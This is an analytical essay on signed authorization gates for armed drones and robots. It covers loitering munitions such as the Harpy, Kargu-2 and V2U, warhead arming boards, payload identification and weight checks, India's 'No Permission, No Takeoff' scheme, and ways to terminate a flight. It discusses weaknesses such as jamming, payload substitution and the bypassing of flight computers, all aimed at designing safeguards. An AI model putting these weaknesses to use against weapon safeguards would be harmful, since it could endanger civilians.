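The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars, shows how early the last human decision can come. The crew chooses an area and a set of radar frequencies. The Harpy flies there, searches for a matching signal and dives on the source without needing anyone to approve that particular target. If the enemy crew switches off the radar, the Harpy can break off and resume circling. The people who launched it may have no way to stop the attack themselves.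 The manufacturer later developed a data link for choosing targets remotely, but Bode and Watts could not verify which mode the Harpy's users employ.

A person's decision to launch a Harpy must also remain valid for hours. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares the Harpy with the HARM, another missile that homes in on radars. The HARM detonates about four and a half minutes after launch, whereas the Harpy can search for two and a half hours. The manufacturer now advertises nine hours. A commander can reasonably predict what will be near a radar in five minutes, but nine hours is long enough for a ceasefire to begin or friendly troops to move in.

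The dispute over the Kargu-2, a 7 kg Turkish quadcopter with a range of 10 km, is about whether anyone made a later decision. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces of Libya's Government of National Accord had attacked retreating fighters in 2020 with weapons "such as" the Kargu-2. The panel said the weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data connection to an operator. But it did not say outright that the Kargu-2 had operated autonomously, or that its strikes had hurt anyone.

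STM, the manufacturer, denied that the drone had carried out autonomous attacks, and its chief executive said the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pushed a button. Before the UN report, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Afterwards it said autonomy was for navigation only. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its wording, not the drone. If they're right, the operator's role depends on a software setting that outsiders cannot see. A gate on the detonator circuit would require a signed order for at least the explosion in either mode.

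On American systems the human decision usually comes later. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes earlier versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 as largely piloted by people, who had to give up control only at the final dive. The munition could then pursue the selected target even without a connection. A gate could therefore receive a signed order for a particular target while the link still worked, but officials might be unable to withdraw it once the dive had begun.

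Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 can reportedly carry out the whole mission without a person. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether to engage or abort. It attributes this restriction to both the system's design and standard operating procedure. A procedure restrains an operator who follows it, but not a hijacker or a faulty program. An authorization gate would turn the procedure into a physical restriction, but only for the functions behind the gate.

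The IonStrike is an American interceptor made by DZYNE Technologies. According to Andargachew (2026), in *Army Air Defenders assess IonStrike interceptors to support Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*, its operator can abort an engagement after launch or assign the interceptor to another target, for instance if the first turns out to be friendly. This lets a commander launch before deciding whether to strike, which a fire-and-forget interceptor does not allow. Andargachew is an army officer describing a weapon under test, and the army still planned to assess the abort function that summer.

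The reassignment function complicates an authorization gate. If officials signed an order for one target, a strict gate would require a new order for the next within the seconds or minutes an air defender has. If the first order covered any hostile drone in the area, the operator would choose the target. An aborted interceptor is also still flying at speed and has to come down somewhere.

### A drone with no receiver

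Russia's V2U is the hardest case for any gate that depends on an order given in flight. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence described the drone's key feature as the ability to search for and select targets autonomously (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, UNITED24 Media's account of the same disclosure, adds that the drone navigates by comparing its camera image with stored photographs of the terrain. Operators could also fly it manually over a mobile network, using a Ukrainian SIM card.

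At least some later V2U drones lacked that link. Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) quotes the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, who said in September 2025 that earlier V2Us had carried a modem but that he had now seen a third captured example without one. Those drones had no communication channel at all, so there was no link to jam. An authorization gate on such a drone could not receive an order after launch.

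The evidence that no one controls these drones in flight is stronger than the evidence that software chooses their targets. Wreckage can show that a drone had no modem, but a drone without one might have been flying to fixed coordinates. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* also cites the onboard computer and behaviour such as independent target selection, and concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Much of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. The V2U may also be unusual. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* says that drones with machine-learning features still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally need some communication.

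Whether the drone follows coordinates or chooses its own target matters little for the authorization gate, because nobody can intervene after launch in either case.

### When launch is the last human decision

Analysts cited by Bode and Watts say the Shahed-136 flies to coordinates that the crew entered before launch and cannot hit moving targets. Some of these drones may be able to receive new coordinates in flight. If a drone has no working link, the crew makes the last human decision when they launch it. A gate at any later step must either receive a signed order in flight, which requires a link, or accept one that officials signed before takeoff.

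Sending the order while the drone is in flight lets officials decide with recent information. A common type of digital signature is 64 bytes, so three signatures and a short list of limits would fit in a few hundred bytes, far less than a second of video. A drone could therefore receive an order over a link much too poor to show the target to the officials signing the order. They would then have to rely on another source, such as a reconnaissance aircraft.

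The military objection is that an enemy could disarm the whole fleet with jammers. A gate that requires a message has to keep the warhead locked when none arrives, since otherwise anyone could defeat it by blocking the signal. Brookings similarly objects that requiring human approval in flight undermines these weapons in jammed areas, where they are most useful. An army that removed the modems from its drones to escape jamming would be unlikely to put receivers back for the sake of a gate.

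If the order is signed before launch, the drone needs no receiver, but the later gate adds less protection. If that gate only checks the signature again, it repeats the launch check. It becomes useful if the order sets limits and the gate checks the drone's situation against them. Suppose the order permits arming only inside a ten-kilometre square between noon and two o'clock. If a hijacker diverted the drone to a town outside the square, the warhead would stay locked. It would also stay locked if a navigation error took the drone outside the square. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 km on its own could go wrong along the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians.

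Such a gate can't detect that officials have cancelled the attack. It relies on a remembered check, which Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted, and the weapon's long endurance makes that reliance more dangerous. A shorter time window reduces the problem but leaves less time to search. The gate also needs reliable position data, and Bode and Watts note that satellite navigation is vulnerable to jamming and false signals. A drone that mistakenly places itself inside the square would arm in the wrong location, even if the order was genuine.

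### Arming as a substitute for release

Engineers looking for a single step to treat as release would probably choose arming. It happens at a definite point, has no use in ordinary flight, and depends on a small piece of hardware. Hubina, in *Ukrainian company Vyriy presents solutions for new drone application scenarios*, describes one such piece of hardware, a Ukrainian-made board called Popcorn that controls when a drone's warhead goes off. A mechanical safety device on the board breaks the detonator circuit during preparation and transport. The manufacturer also claims four stages of protection against uncontrolled activation, but its press service is the only source for that claim.

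A physical break in the firing circuit protects against more than a software setting does, because it blocks the fire command even if the flight computer is faulty or hijacked. The board can also trigger the warhead in more than one way, including by remote command. A gate on the contact trigger alone would miss the remote command, but a gate on the circuit they share would cover both and come close to complete mediation of the intended explosion.

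Like a safe-and-arm device, the safety device on the Popcorn board protects the crew but doesn't check anyone's authority. Somebody presumably removes it before the flight. An authorization gate would keep the same circuit open in the air until it had verified an order.

Such a gate would conflict with some functions that designers value, such as self-destruction. According to Vyriy, the board destroys itself automatically after 48 hours, which the company presents as a safety feature. If the gate blocks every detonation, a drone that crashes without an order leaves a live warhead for somebody to find. If designers exempt self-destruction, the drone can explode without a signature, and an attacker might be able to place it somewhere and wait. Designers could require the launch order to authorize self-destruction in advance, within a stated area, but that wouldn't help with a drone stolen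 and flown without an order.

Arming is a poor substitute for release, however, because it doesn't control the impact. A gate that keeps a bomber's rack shut keeps the bomb from reaching the target, but a munition with an unarmed warhead still reaches it, in most cases fast enough to kill someone it strikes. Release on a bomber therefore corresponds to both launch and arming on a munition. A designer who wants the equivalent of a locked rack needs a gate at both steps, and even then a munition whose launch was authorized can crash into something no one authorized it to hit.

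A strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether the impact or the warhead caused the harm. The Norwegian site Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, says a small Russian drone was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and that its remains killed three civilians. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says the drone exploded. Both could be true, since a crash can set off a warhead. Neither account establishes whether the three people would have survived if the warhead had been locked.

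According to International Business Times, operators sent the drone to the general area and its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found object-recognition software in the wreckage, which is stronger evidence for this account than a missing antenna would be. If the investigators are right, the drone was attacking as its operators intended, and a launch gate given a valid Russian order would have allowed the launch. A locked warhead would have prevented the planned explosion. But a drone that hits a propane tank may start a fire or an explosion even if its warhead doesn't detonate, so the choice of target could still have caused much of the harm that the lock was meant to prevent.

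The lock also works only on warheads that contain it. Many loitering munitions accept different warheads for different missions, so designers would have to build the gate into every warhead or into a connection they all need. On Rafael's Spike Firefly, a small Israeli munition for urban combat, crews can replace the warhead with a second battery, which extends its flying time from 15 minutes to 30. The arming gate then has nothing to lock, but the drone can still fly into someone at any point during those 30 minutes.

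## Can the gate reach payloads the vehicle was never designed to carry?

Rafael designed the Spike Firefly to take a second battery in place of its warhead. Someone with a workshop might fit an explosive that Rafael never designed, and a gate inside the approved warhead would not be connected to it.

A gate inside a warhead protects that warhead wherever it goes. A thief who moves the warhead to a different drone still can't make it detonate as designed.

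In Ukraine, both armies routinely arm vehicles that their manufacturers never designed to carry weapons. Soldiers drop grenades from consumer camera quadcopters, often using a simple add-on without changing the drone. An ordinary accessory output can be repurposed as a trigger. The manufacturer of a camera drone had no weapon function to put behind a gate.

Military supply chains create a similar gap. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, reports that Ukrainian units often receive drones and munitions through separate channels, or assemble the munitions on site. One anonymous serviceman estimated that about 90% of the military's drone munitions are improvised, though the share may be falling, since she also describes professional manufacturers entering the market. He recalled a brigade that received 7-inch drones and, separately, 8.5 kg bombs that were apparently far too heavy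 for them. If nobody checks that the drones can carry the bombs, it seems unlikely that anyone would ensure that at least one of them contains a gate.

When crews routinely improvise munitions, they also give more people access to an ungated weapon. A remote hijacker can't load a drone, but one who takes over in flight may be able to release an improvised munition that the legitimate crew has already attached.

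### Robots built for other work

Ground robots have the same weakness. In July 2016, Dallas police cornered a gunman suspected of killing five officers. After negotiations failed, they killed him with an explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot. Experts told The Texas Tribune (2016) that US police had never before used a robot to kill someone. According to VOA, robots of this type typically have an arm with a gripper, and police placed the explosive there.

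The officers' own department authorized the use of the robot in Dallas. But a weapon gate would have had little to lock, because the robot had no weapon. Its arm held a dangerous object at a distance from people, as it does in ordinary bomb disposal. A gate on the arm would have required a signed order every time a technician wanted to remove a suspicious bag.

In October 2022, six robotics companies (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so. In their joint letter, which ANYbotics published as *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, they also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They did not object to existing technologies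 that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

The pledge restrains the companies much more than their customers. Open Robotics maintains ROS, free software that developers around the world use to build robots. It conceded in its statement on the pledge, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), that its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit the use of its technology in weapons. A company that sells hardware can at least refuse a customer, but it has little control over what a later owner bolts on.

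Unitree, a Chinese company that makes four-legged robots, is the obvious test of the pledge. Military Times (2022) noted that a video released that July, three months before the letter, showed a Unitree robot firing a weapon. Four years later, Reuters' *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs* reported that Chinese state television had shown a modified Unitree B1 firing a mounted assault rifle. The Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. Unitree says its robots are for civilian use, and the footage alone doesn't establish who modified the B1 or whether the company helped, so it is weak evidence that Unitree broke its pledge. It is still good evidence that the pledge did not keep rifles off the company's robots.

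Export controls are similarly limited because they affect who receives a robot but can't control what the recipient attaches to it. CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge* reports that China, citing military uses such as reconnaissance, will require export licences for some fast legged robots from 29 December 2026.

The signatories also asked lawmakers to act, and Boston Dynamics testified in support of a Massachusetts bill in July 2025, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). The bill's text, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would make it a crime to knowingly make, sell, possess or operate a robot "equipped or mounted with a weapon". It exempts the Department of Defense, the state's National Guard and defence contractors working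 within their contracts. The House passed it in May 2026 by 155 votes to 1. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in a Senate committee at the end of August, after the formal session was due to end on 31 July. California's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024 because he thought it would restrict the police too much.

One clause of the Massachusetts bill allows waivers for developing or testing technology that detects, prevents or mitigates unauthorized weaponization, similar to the technical features the signatories promised to explore. The legislators presumably regard that technology as unfinished. Designers could attempt it in at least three ways: by controlling what the vehicle supplies to a payload, requiring the payload to identify itself, or weighing the payload.

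### Locking the payload station

Designers can control what the vehicle gives a payload even if they didn't foresee that payload. Many payloads rely on the vehicle for power, data, and either a release signal or the opening of a latch. A gate at the payload station, where the payload attaches, could withhold all of these until it had verified a signed order.

Military aircraft already have a signal, called release consent, that does part of this job. It is part of MIL-STD-1760, a US military standard for the electrical connection between an aircraft and its stores, meaning the bombs, missiles, pods and other equipment it carries. The standard's scope, reproduced in EverySpec's *MIL-STD-1760 Rev. D*, describes a common interface for operating stores on aircraft. According to Tonex, a company that teaches courses on the standard, release consent ensures that a store accepts a hazardous command,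 such as an instruction to arm a warhead, only when the command is authorized.

"Authorized" means much less here than it does for an authorization gate. The aircraft turns on the release-consent signal, and the store can't distinguish a strike ordered by an official from one ordered by a hijacked computer. Designers could put a signature check in front of the signal so that the aircraft can't turn it on without a valid order.

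Gates would also have to cover the other connections between the vehicle and its payload. The *BRU 57 System Performance Specification*, which describes a bomb rack, lists separate interfaces for release consent, data and several power supplies. A gate on release consent alone would leave the power on, which might be all an improvised payload needed. The mechanical latch needs a gate as well, because a heavy object can kill someone just by falling.

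Release consent works because the store's designers built it to reject an arming command unless the consent signal is on. SAE International's *AS5716A Standard Electrical and Logical Interface for Airborne Fuzing Systems* (2012) also lets a fuze use this type of interface to monitor whether the release was intentional. An improvised payload contains none of this logic, so withholding consent has no effect on it.

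The aircraft may not detect the payload at all. Under MIL-STD-1760, an aircraft detects a store by checking whether current can flow out along one wire and back along another. The two wires are joined inside the store, so an object strapped to the airframe doesn't complete the circuit, and the station appears empty.

Gating the stations would still stop payloads that depend on the vehicle, and the insider would have to supply whatever the gate withheld. Complete mediation would also require the gate to cover every other output that software can switch, including accessory outputs. That is reasonable on a bomber but awkward on a camera drone, whose owner expects accessories to work without authorization from three officials.

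A payload with its own battery and its own timer or remote trigger can work without anything from the station. So can one that goes off on contact, as long as the vehicle can carry it to the target. A station gate can withhold only transport from these payloads.

### Making the payload identify itself

The scope of a signed order could name the permitted payload, such as one camera of a particular model. The gate would then have to identify what is attached. To allow this, a manufacturer could build a chip with its own private key into each approved payload. Before takeoff, the gate would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it, and the gate would check the signature against its list of approved payloads. Because the number changes every time, an attacker could not reuse a recorded answer.

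This would be good at catching honest mistakes. If the 8.5 kg bombs had carried such chips, the small drones could have rejected them automatically. It would also stop a crew from fitting a live warhead when the order allowed only a camera, if the warhead had a chip.

An improvised payload has no chip to reply to the gate, so the gate can't distinguish it from an empty station. Designers could make the gate require a signed reply from every station, including empty ones, which would have covers containing chips. This would block improvised payloads at the stations, but the insider could still attach one elsewhere on the airframe. The approved camera can stay in place and reply correctly while an explosive hangs next to it, because a valid reply proves only that the chip is present.

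An army that improvises its munitions would also find the rule hard to accept. Kryzhanivska reports that a Ukrainian government project launched in 2023 led to the approval of 370 new munition types, 250 of them for uncrewed systems. Officials cut approval times to a few days by suspending requirements under 19 regulations. Adding a chip to 250 factory designs would be slow but feasible. It is much harder to see how the rule would apply to DrukArmiia, a network of about 2,500 volunteers who ship more than 110,000 munitions a month with no explosives in them. Troops often finish these munitions near the front.

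If the serviceman's 90% figure is roughly right, a strict identification rule would ground most of Ukraine's armed drones. Commanders would demand an exemption, perhaps a general-purpose chip that units could attach to whatever they had made. The gate would then accept anything carrying that chip and could no longer identify the payload. An air force that buys all its weapons from a few manufacturers could adopt identification much more easily.

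### Weighing the vehicle

A hidden payload adds mass to the vehicle wherever it is attached, so a gate could compare the mass declared in the signed order with the mass the vehicle is carrying. A multirotor drone can estimate its own mass from its rotor speeds.

In a steady hover, the thrust equals the weight. Thrust grows with the square of rotor speed, so

kω² = mg

where ω is the rotor speed, m is the total mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and k depends on the rotors and the density of the air. Suppose a 10 kg drone carries 2 kg that nobody declared. Its thrust has to rise by 20%, and its rotor speed by a factor of √1.2, or about 9.5%. In the ideal case, hovering power grows as thrust to the power of 1.5, so the battery has to supply about 31% more. The flight computer often has the rotor speed and battery current already, in which case the check needs little new hardware.

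But other things change rotor speed too. Air is about 11% less dense on a 35°C day than on a freezing one, so the same drone must spin its rotors 6% faster to hover. A gate that ignored the temperature would count this as 1.3 kg of extra payload. With a thermometer and a pressure sensor, the gate could correct most of the error.

Wind is harder to correct for. A drone that tilts 25 degrees to hold position in a strong wind needs 10% more thrust, which looks like another kilogram of weight. The autopilot measures the tilt and can allow for it. But an updraught or a sideways flow of air also changes how much thrust the rotors produce at a given speed, and small drones rarely measure the air moving through their rotors. Averaging over a minute of hovering reduces the effect of gusts, but not the effect of a steady updraught beside a cliff or a tall building.

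Any threshold has to allow for the error that remains after correction. Suppose the corrected estimate for the 10 kg drone has a standard error of 2%, or 200 g, and the errors follow a normal distribution. If the gate stops a flight only when the estimated excess is above 600 g, it will wrongly stop about one correctly declared flight in 740. It would catch the undeclared 2 kg almost always, and an undeclared 1 kg about 98% of the time. It would catch a 350 g grenade, a common size for quadcopters to drop, only about one time in ten.

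The same percentage error gives very different protection on other vehicles. On a 1 kg quadcopter, 2% is 20 g, and the 350 g grenade raises the rotor speed by 16%, so the check should catch it easily. On the 19-tonne truck from the collision table, 2% is 380 kg, more than the mass of seven of the 50 kg warheads assumed for an attack drone. A mass check is therefore least useful on the vehicles that can carry the most. If the vehicle burns fuel, the gate also has to track how much it has used, because its mass falls during the trip.

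Better sensors would not help if an insider removed 2 kg of approved equipment and attached 2 kg of explosive, because the total mass would be unchanged. Comparing the speeds of the individual rotors would reveal an off-centre payload, which might expose a careless substitution but not a careful one.

Substitution is even easier when the vehicle can lawfully carry cargo. If an order lets a delivery drone carry a 2 kg parcel, the gate can confirm the parcel's weight but not whether it contains medicine or explosives. Supply trucks and robot dogs have the same problem because they also carry varied loads. People outside the vehicle would have to inspect the cargo and seal it before signing the order.

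The comparison also has to happen before the flight, or in the first seconds of hovering close to the ground. The rotors slow down suddenly when the drone drops its payload, so the gate would detect a grenade most clearly when it was too late to stop its release. Load sensors in the landing gear would allow a measurement before takeoff, with less interference from wind.

Even a perfect measurement can only show that something is wrong. If the undeclared payload has its own timer or trigger, cutting power to the payload station won't disarm it. The gate can still keep the vehicle from leaving, but only if it controls the motors.

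## Would a signed permission to launch and move close the gap?

A gate that controls the motors stops far more than overloaded drones, because a vehicle that can't start can't ram anything, crash into anyone or deliver an explosive. This is true whether the vehicle has an approved warhead, an improvised one or none, so a launch gate also covers supply trucks and camera drones, which a warhead gate does not.

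The protection lasts only until launch. Suppose an army has 10,000 reusable vehicles that each make five half-hour trips a day. Each vehicle moves for 2.5 hours a day, so on average about 1,040 are moving at any moment. If planted code ordered the whole fleet to ram something, a launch gate would hold back nearly 9,000 vehicles but not the 1,040 already moving, and an attacker could choose a time when more were moving. The code could also wait on each vehicle until its next authorized trip, which would eventually reach the whole fleet, though not all at once.

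A launch gate is most useful against an insider who wants to steal a parked vehicle, provided it is in the right place. If the gate is in the flight computer and the motor controllers accept commands from any computer, the insider can replace the flight computer with another. A gate on the motors' power supply would block this bypass. A winged drone launched by a catapult or booster rocket also needs a gate on the catapult or booster, since the drone can glide some distance with its engine off.

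### India's "No Permission, No Takeoff"

India has tried something close to this for civil drones with "No Permission, No Takeoff" (NPNT). A discussion draft, the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *National Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management Policy* (2020), describes how it works. The pilot submits a flight plan to Digital Sky, the government's online platform. If the plan is approved, the platform issues a "Permission Artefact", a signed and encrypted file that sets the permitted space and time for that one flight. Without a valid file, the drone doesn't take off. If it leaves the permitted area, it has to return home automatically.

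The Ministry of Civil Aviation claimed that the platform would therefore show where every drone could be without tracking any of them. That is true only of drones that contain the check and navigate correctly.

The drone's flight module, which contains the flight controller, does the checking. It holds the platform's public key for verifying the permission file and its own private key for signing a flight log. The *NPNT Test SOP* (2021), a procedure for testing compliance, requires testers to check the logs from flights deliberately flown outside their limits. When a flight runs over its time, the log must show a takeoff inside the permitted period, then breach entries at least once a second, then a landing after the permission has expired. The procedure therefore allows for a drone spending some time in the air without permission.

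How well the module protects its keys depends on its compliance level. *Flight Module Compliance Levels* (2026), from the Automotive Research Association of India, defines two. At Level 0, ordinary software on the module does the signing and encryption. At Level 1, this happens in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that users and other programs can't reach. A weapon would need at least Level 1, because at Level 0 the check runs on the same computer as the flight software it is supposed to restrain.

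*Augmenting Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) to PX4 source code*, an engineer's account of adding NPNT to a drone, shows how little memory a flight controller can have to spare for cryptography. The engineer used PX4, a widely used flight-control program, on a Pixhawk controller board with about 256 kilobytes of memory. The normal flight tasks used most of it, and the board stopped responding when the cryptographic code ran alongside them. The engineer solved this by running the heavy calculations just before the flight tasks start. That is early enough for a launch gate, which has to verify only one file. But the Pixhawk has no trusted execution environment, so the result reached only Level 0. The engineer planned to test the automatic return in simulation.

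Quidich Innovation Labs and Asteria Aerospace carried out the first compliant flight in 2020, in Tumakuru in southern India, as Ishwar reported in *No-permission, no-takeoff policy*. The drone regulations had taken effect well over a year earlier, in December 2018. In March 2021 the government applied NPNT to every drone heavier than 250 grams, the upper limit of the "nano" class, according to Mondaq's *The Unmanned Aircraft System Rules, 2021*.

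The government reversed course five months later. Rule 12 of the *Drone Rules, 2021*, published in the Gazette of India that August, states that the government "may, in future" require NPNT hardware and firmware, after at least six months' notice. The same rules let pilots fly without prior permission in green zones, which are mostly airspace up to 120 metres above the ground, away from airports and sensitive sites. A government backgrounder, the Press Information Bureau's *The Drone Rules, 2021* (2022), confirms that this applies to drones of up to 500 kg, two and a half times the mass of a Shahed-type attack drone.

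Commentators disagree about whether NPNT is now compulsory. Mondaq's *Drone Regulatory Developments In India* calls it mandatory, which conflicts with the wording of rule 12. A National Law Review commentary on the new rules found no mandatory safety features in force. Narang complained in *Civil Drone Certification and Atmanirbharta Challenges in India* (2024) that India lacked initiatives to develop, validate and adopt the technology. A minister told parliament in July 2026 that flights in green zones still need no prior permission (The Tribune, *Centre counts drone reforms, says 49,000 remote pilots trained till July 15*, 2026). The requirement therefore looks dormant, at least for most low-level flights.

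NPNT could return under the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Draft Civil Drone (Promotion and Regulation) Bill, 2025* (2025). Clause 8 would forbid anyone to make, sell or operate a drone without the safety and security features that the government prescribes, or to tamper with those features. The bill defines security features to include technology to "ensure authorized manipulation" of the aircraft, which is broad enough to cover NPNT. Mondaq's legal commentary *The Draft Civil Drone (Promotion And Regulation) Bill, 2025* treats the bill as a proposal that parliament has yet to enact.

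India's experience is good evidence that engineers can build a signed launch permission into a cheap drone, but much weaker evidence about weapons. The 2021 rules and the draft bill both exclude the armed forces. The permission file limits only where and when a drone may fly, so the same file would work whether the drone carried a camera or a grenade. Rule 27 separately bans carrying arms or explosives without written permission, but that legal ban doesn't physically prevent an armed drone from flying.

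The protection against swapped parts also depends mostly on people obeying the law. The Gazette of India text ties each drone's registration to the serial number of its flight control module, and an owner who replaces the module has to update the register before flying again, which a thief won't do.

The government presented the 2021 rules as a way to help the industry grow, and the National Law Review commentary called the long list of required features a worry for manufacturers. If a civil regulator gave up per-flight permission for convenience, commanders in a war would have stronger reasons to drop it from a military version.

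### Why nobody can sign each movement

A launch permission leaves everything after takeoff unchecked, but requiring a signature for each movement as well would be impractical. A multirotor's flight controller typically adjusts the motors several hundred times a second. At 400 adjustments a second, a 20-minute flight involves 480,000 of them. An official who spent 30 seconds on each would need 4,000 hours, about two working years, to approve one flight, and requiring three signers would triple the hours of work.

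Signing commands faster wouldn't solve the problem, because a single command doesn't show where the vehicle is going. An instruction to spin one motor 2% faster looks the same whether the drone is delivering medicine to a hospital roof or diving at the hospital's windows, so a person who saw only that instruction would have no reason to refuse it. A computer could sign hundreds of commands a second, but if it signed everything the flight software sent, its signature would prove only that the software had sent the command.

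Officials can sign an order that sets limits on a flight. It might let one vehicle fly once between 14:00 and 14:40, in a corridor 2 km wide and 15 km long, below 300 metres and below 25 m/s. The gate can check these limits against the vehicle's clock and sensors, but the flight software, or a hijacker, can do anything within them. The corridor covers 30 square kilometres, so if it crosses a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, a hijacker could reach about 30,000 people without another signature.

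### The signing load

Even one order per trip is a lot of work for a large fleet. If 10,000 vehicles make five sorties a day, officials have to approve 50,000 sorties. With three signers spending 30 seconds each:

50,000 × 3 × 30 seconds = 4.5 million seconds = 1,250 person-hours a day

Under the three-of-five rule from the earlier example, the five officials would have to work an average of 250 hours each per day. An army could instead appoint 156 signers, who would each sign for eight hours without a break. But if any three of them can approve a flight, the number of trios that could misuse that power rises from ten to 620,620, and an outsider has far more keys to steal.

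Shorter permissions increase the workload. If an order lasted ten minutes and officials renewed it during the flight, each half-hour trip would need three orders, and the total would rise to 3,750 person-hours.

The work of signing orders depends mainly on how often vehicles go out. By Ukraine's account, Russia launched 1,300 Shaheds within 24 hours. Signing an order for each would have taken 32.5 person-hours, or 6.5 hours for each of five officials. Individual orders are therefore feasible for a fairly large force of one-way attack drones. They are much harder for the trucks, supply drones and reconnaissance aircraft that go out several times a day, which a warhead gate restricts least.

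Under this pressure, officials would start to sign in bulk. A single file could list 100 flights, each with its own narrow corridor, which would cut the load for the large fleet from 1,250 person-hours to 12.5. A hijacker would gain nothing, since each vehicle would still have to stay in its own corridor. But each signer would spend only 0.3 seconds on each flight, so an insider who added a bad route to the list would probably get all three signatures for it.

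A looser order could let all 100 vehicles fly anywhere in a district. If each task needs 10 square kilometres and the district covers 1,000, every vehicle can reach 100 times the area its task requires. A busy headquarters would probably prefer this order because it would not need a new one whenever a task changed. But it is less safe, because it removes both the narrow limits on where a hijacked vehicle can fly and the officials' scrutiny of each route.

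India planned to avoid the load by automating ordinary approvals. According to International Airport Review, an automated process instantly permits or denies each flight request. The ministry's 2020 draft similarly describes software, rather than regulators or air traffic controllers, coordinating operations. Automatic approval is sensible for survey flights over farmland, but for a weapon, the signature would prove only that a request had satisfied a program's rules. Anyone who took over the approving server could launch the fleet with valid permissions, and requiring three signatures from three servers running the same program would add little protection.

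### When permission ends in motion

The gate must also handle a permission that ends while the vehicle is moving, whether because time has expired, the vehicle has left its area or officials have cancelled the order. A truck can brake and stand still, which may block a road but is fairly harmless unless the cargo is dangerous. An aircraft isn't inert until it is on the ground. iSPIRT's *Digital Sky Concept of Operations* (2024), a proposal from an Indian software think tank, points out that a drone can't wait in the air with its engine off, as a car can in a traffic jam.

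Cutting the motors can therefore cause the crash that the gate was meant to prevent. A 10 kg multirotor falling from 100 metres would hit the ground with 9.8 kJ of energy, minus losses to air resistance, which is probably still enough to kill someone. A winged drone could glide. Suppose a 200 kg attack drone is 1,000 metres up and glides eight metres forward for every metre it loses. In still air it could come down anywhere within 8 km, an area of about 200 square kilometres. If the gate had disabled the engine but not the control surfaces, a hijacker could still choose where in that area the drone came down.

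There are several other ways to end the flight.

| Response | What it needs | Main danger | Works if the flight software is faulty or hijacked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch site | Fuel for the trip back and working navigation | A live warhead may come back over the launch crew | Only if separate equipment takes over the flying |
| Loiter | Spare fuel and working navigation | The tanks run dry before a new order arrives | Only if separate equipment takes over the flying |
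| Land at a set place | A suitable site within range and working navigation | An enemy may capture the vehicle and its warhead | Only if separate equipment takes over the flying |
| Flight termination | Independent equipment that can end the flight | The vehicle or its wreckage falls on people below | Yes |

Returning suits reusable drones, and India chose it for drones that leave their area, but it suits one-way attack drones badly. Once such a drone has used half its fuel, it can no longer get back, so requiring that it always be able to return would halve its reach. It also typically has no landing gear, and bringing back a 50 kg warhead could endanger the launch crew.

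Loitering is a better response to a short interruption. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars, already circles while it waits for a signal, so it could wait for new permission and lose little but fuel. But if permission never comes, the drone will run out of fuel and crash wherever it is circling. Designers would therefore also have to specify a final response and choose a waiting area where a crash would do little harm.

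A multirotor can land in any clear space, and crews could load a list of suitable sites before the flight. But landing in enemy territory gives the enemy an intact weapon. The captors still couldn't sign orders, but they could remove the explosive and study the rest, so commanders would probably rather lose the drone in a crash.

All three responses normally rely on the flight software to fly the vehicle. That is fine when an order has expired, but if the software caused the vehicle to leave its area, a command to return is unlikely to work.

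A flight termination system is independent equipment that ends a flight on command or when the vehicle breaks set limits. Rocket ranges use such systems to stop a stray rocket before it reaches a populated area. Depending on the design, the system might shut down the engine, set the controls to make the vehicle spiral down, release a parachute or break the vehicle up with explosives. A parachute that slowed the 200 kg attack drone to 6 m/s would cut its impact energy from 250 kJ to 3.6 kJ, though that could still kill someone underneath. Breaking up the vehicle spreads smaller pieces over a wider area and adds another explosive function that designers have to protect.

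A false alarm also does more damage if the system terminates the flight than if it orders the vehicle to return. In the fleet that flies 50,000 sorties a day, wrongly terminating one in 10,000 would crash five vehicles daily, while wrongly recalling the same number would waste five trips. Designers would therefore probably want the system to make the vehicle return or loiter first, and to terminate the flight only if the vehicle kept heading towards people.

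The command to terminate needs its own protection. If the aircraft accepts the command without a signature, anyone with a suitable transmitter can bring it down. If the aircraft requires a signature, a jammer can still block the command while the aircraft flies on. And if the aircraft terminates automatically whenever it loses contact, an attacker can destroy the fleet by jamming its communications.

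### Always and never

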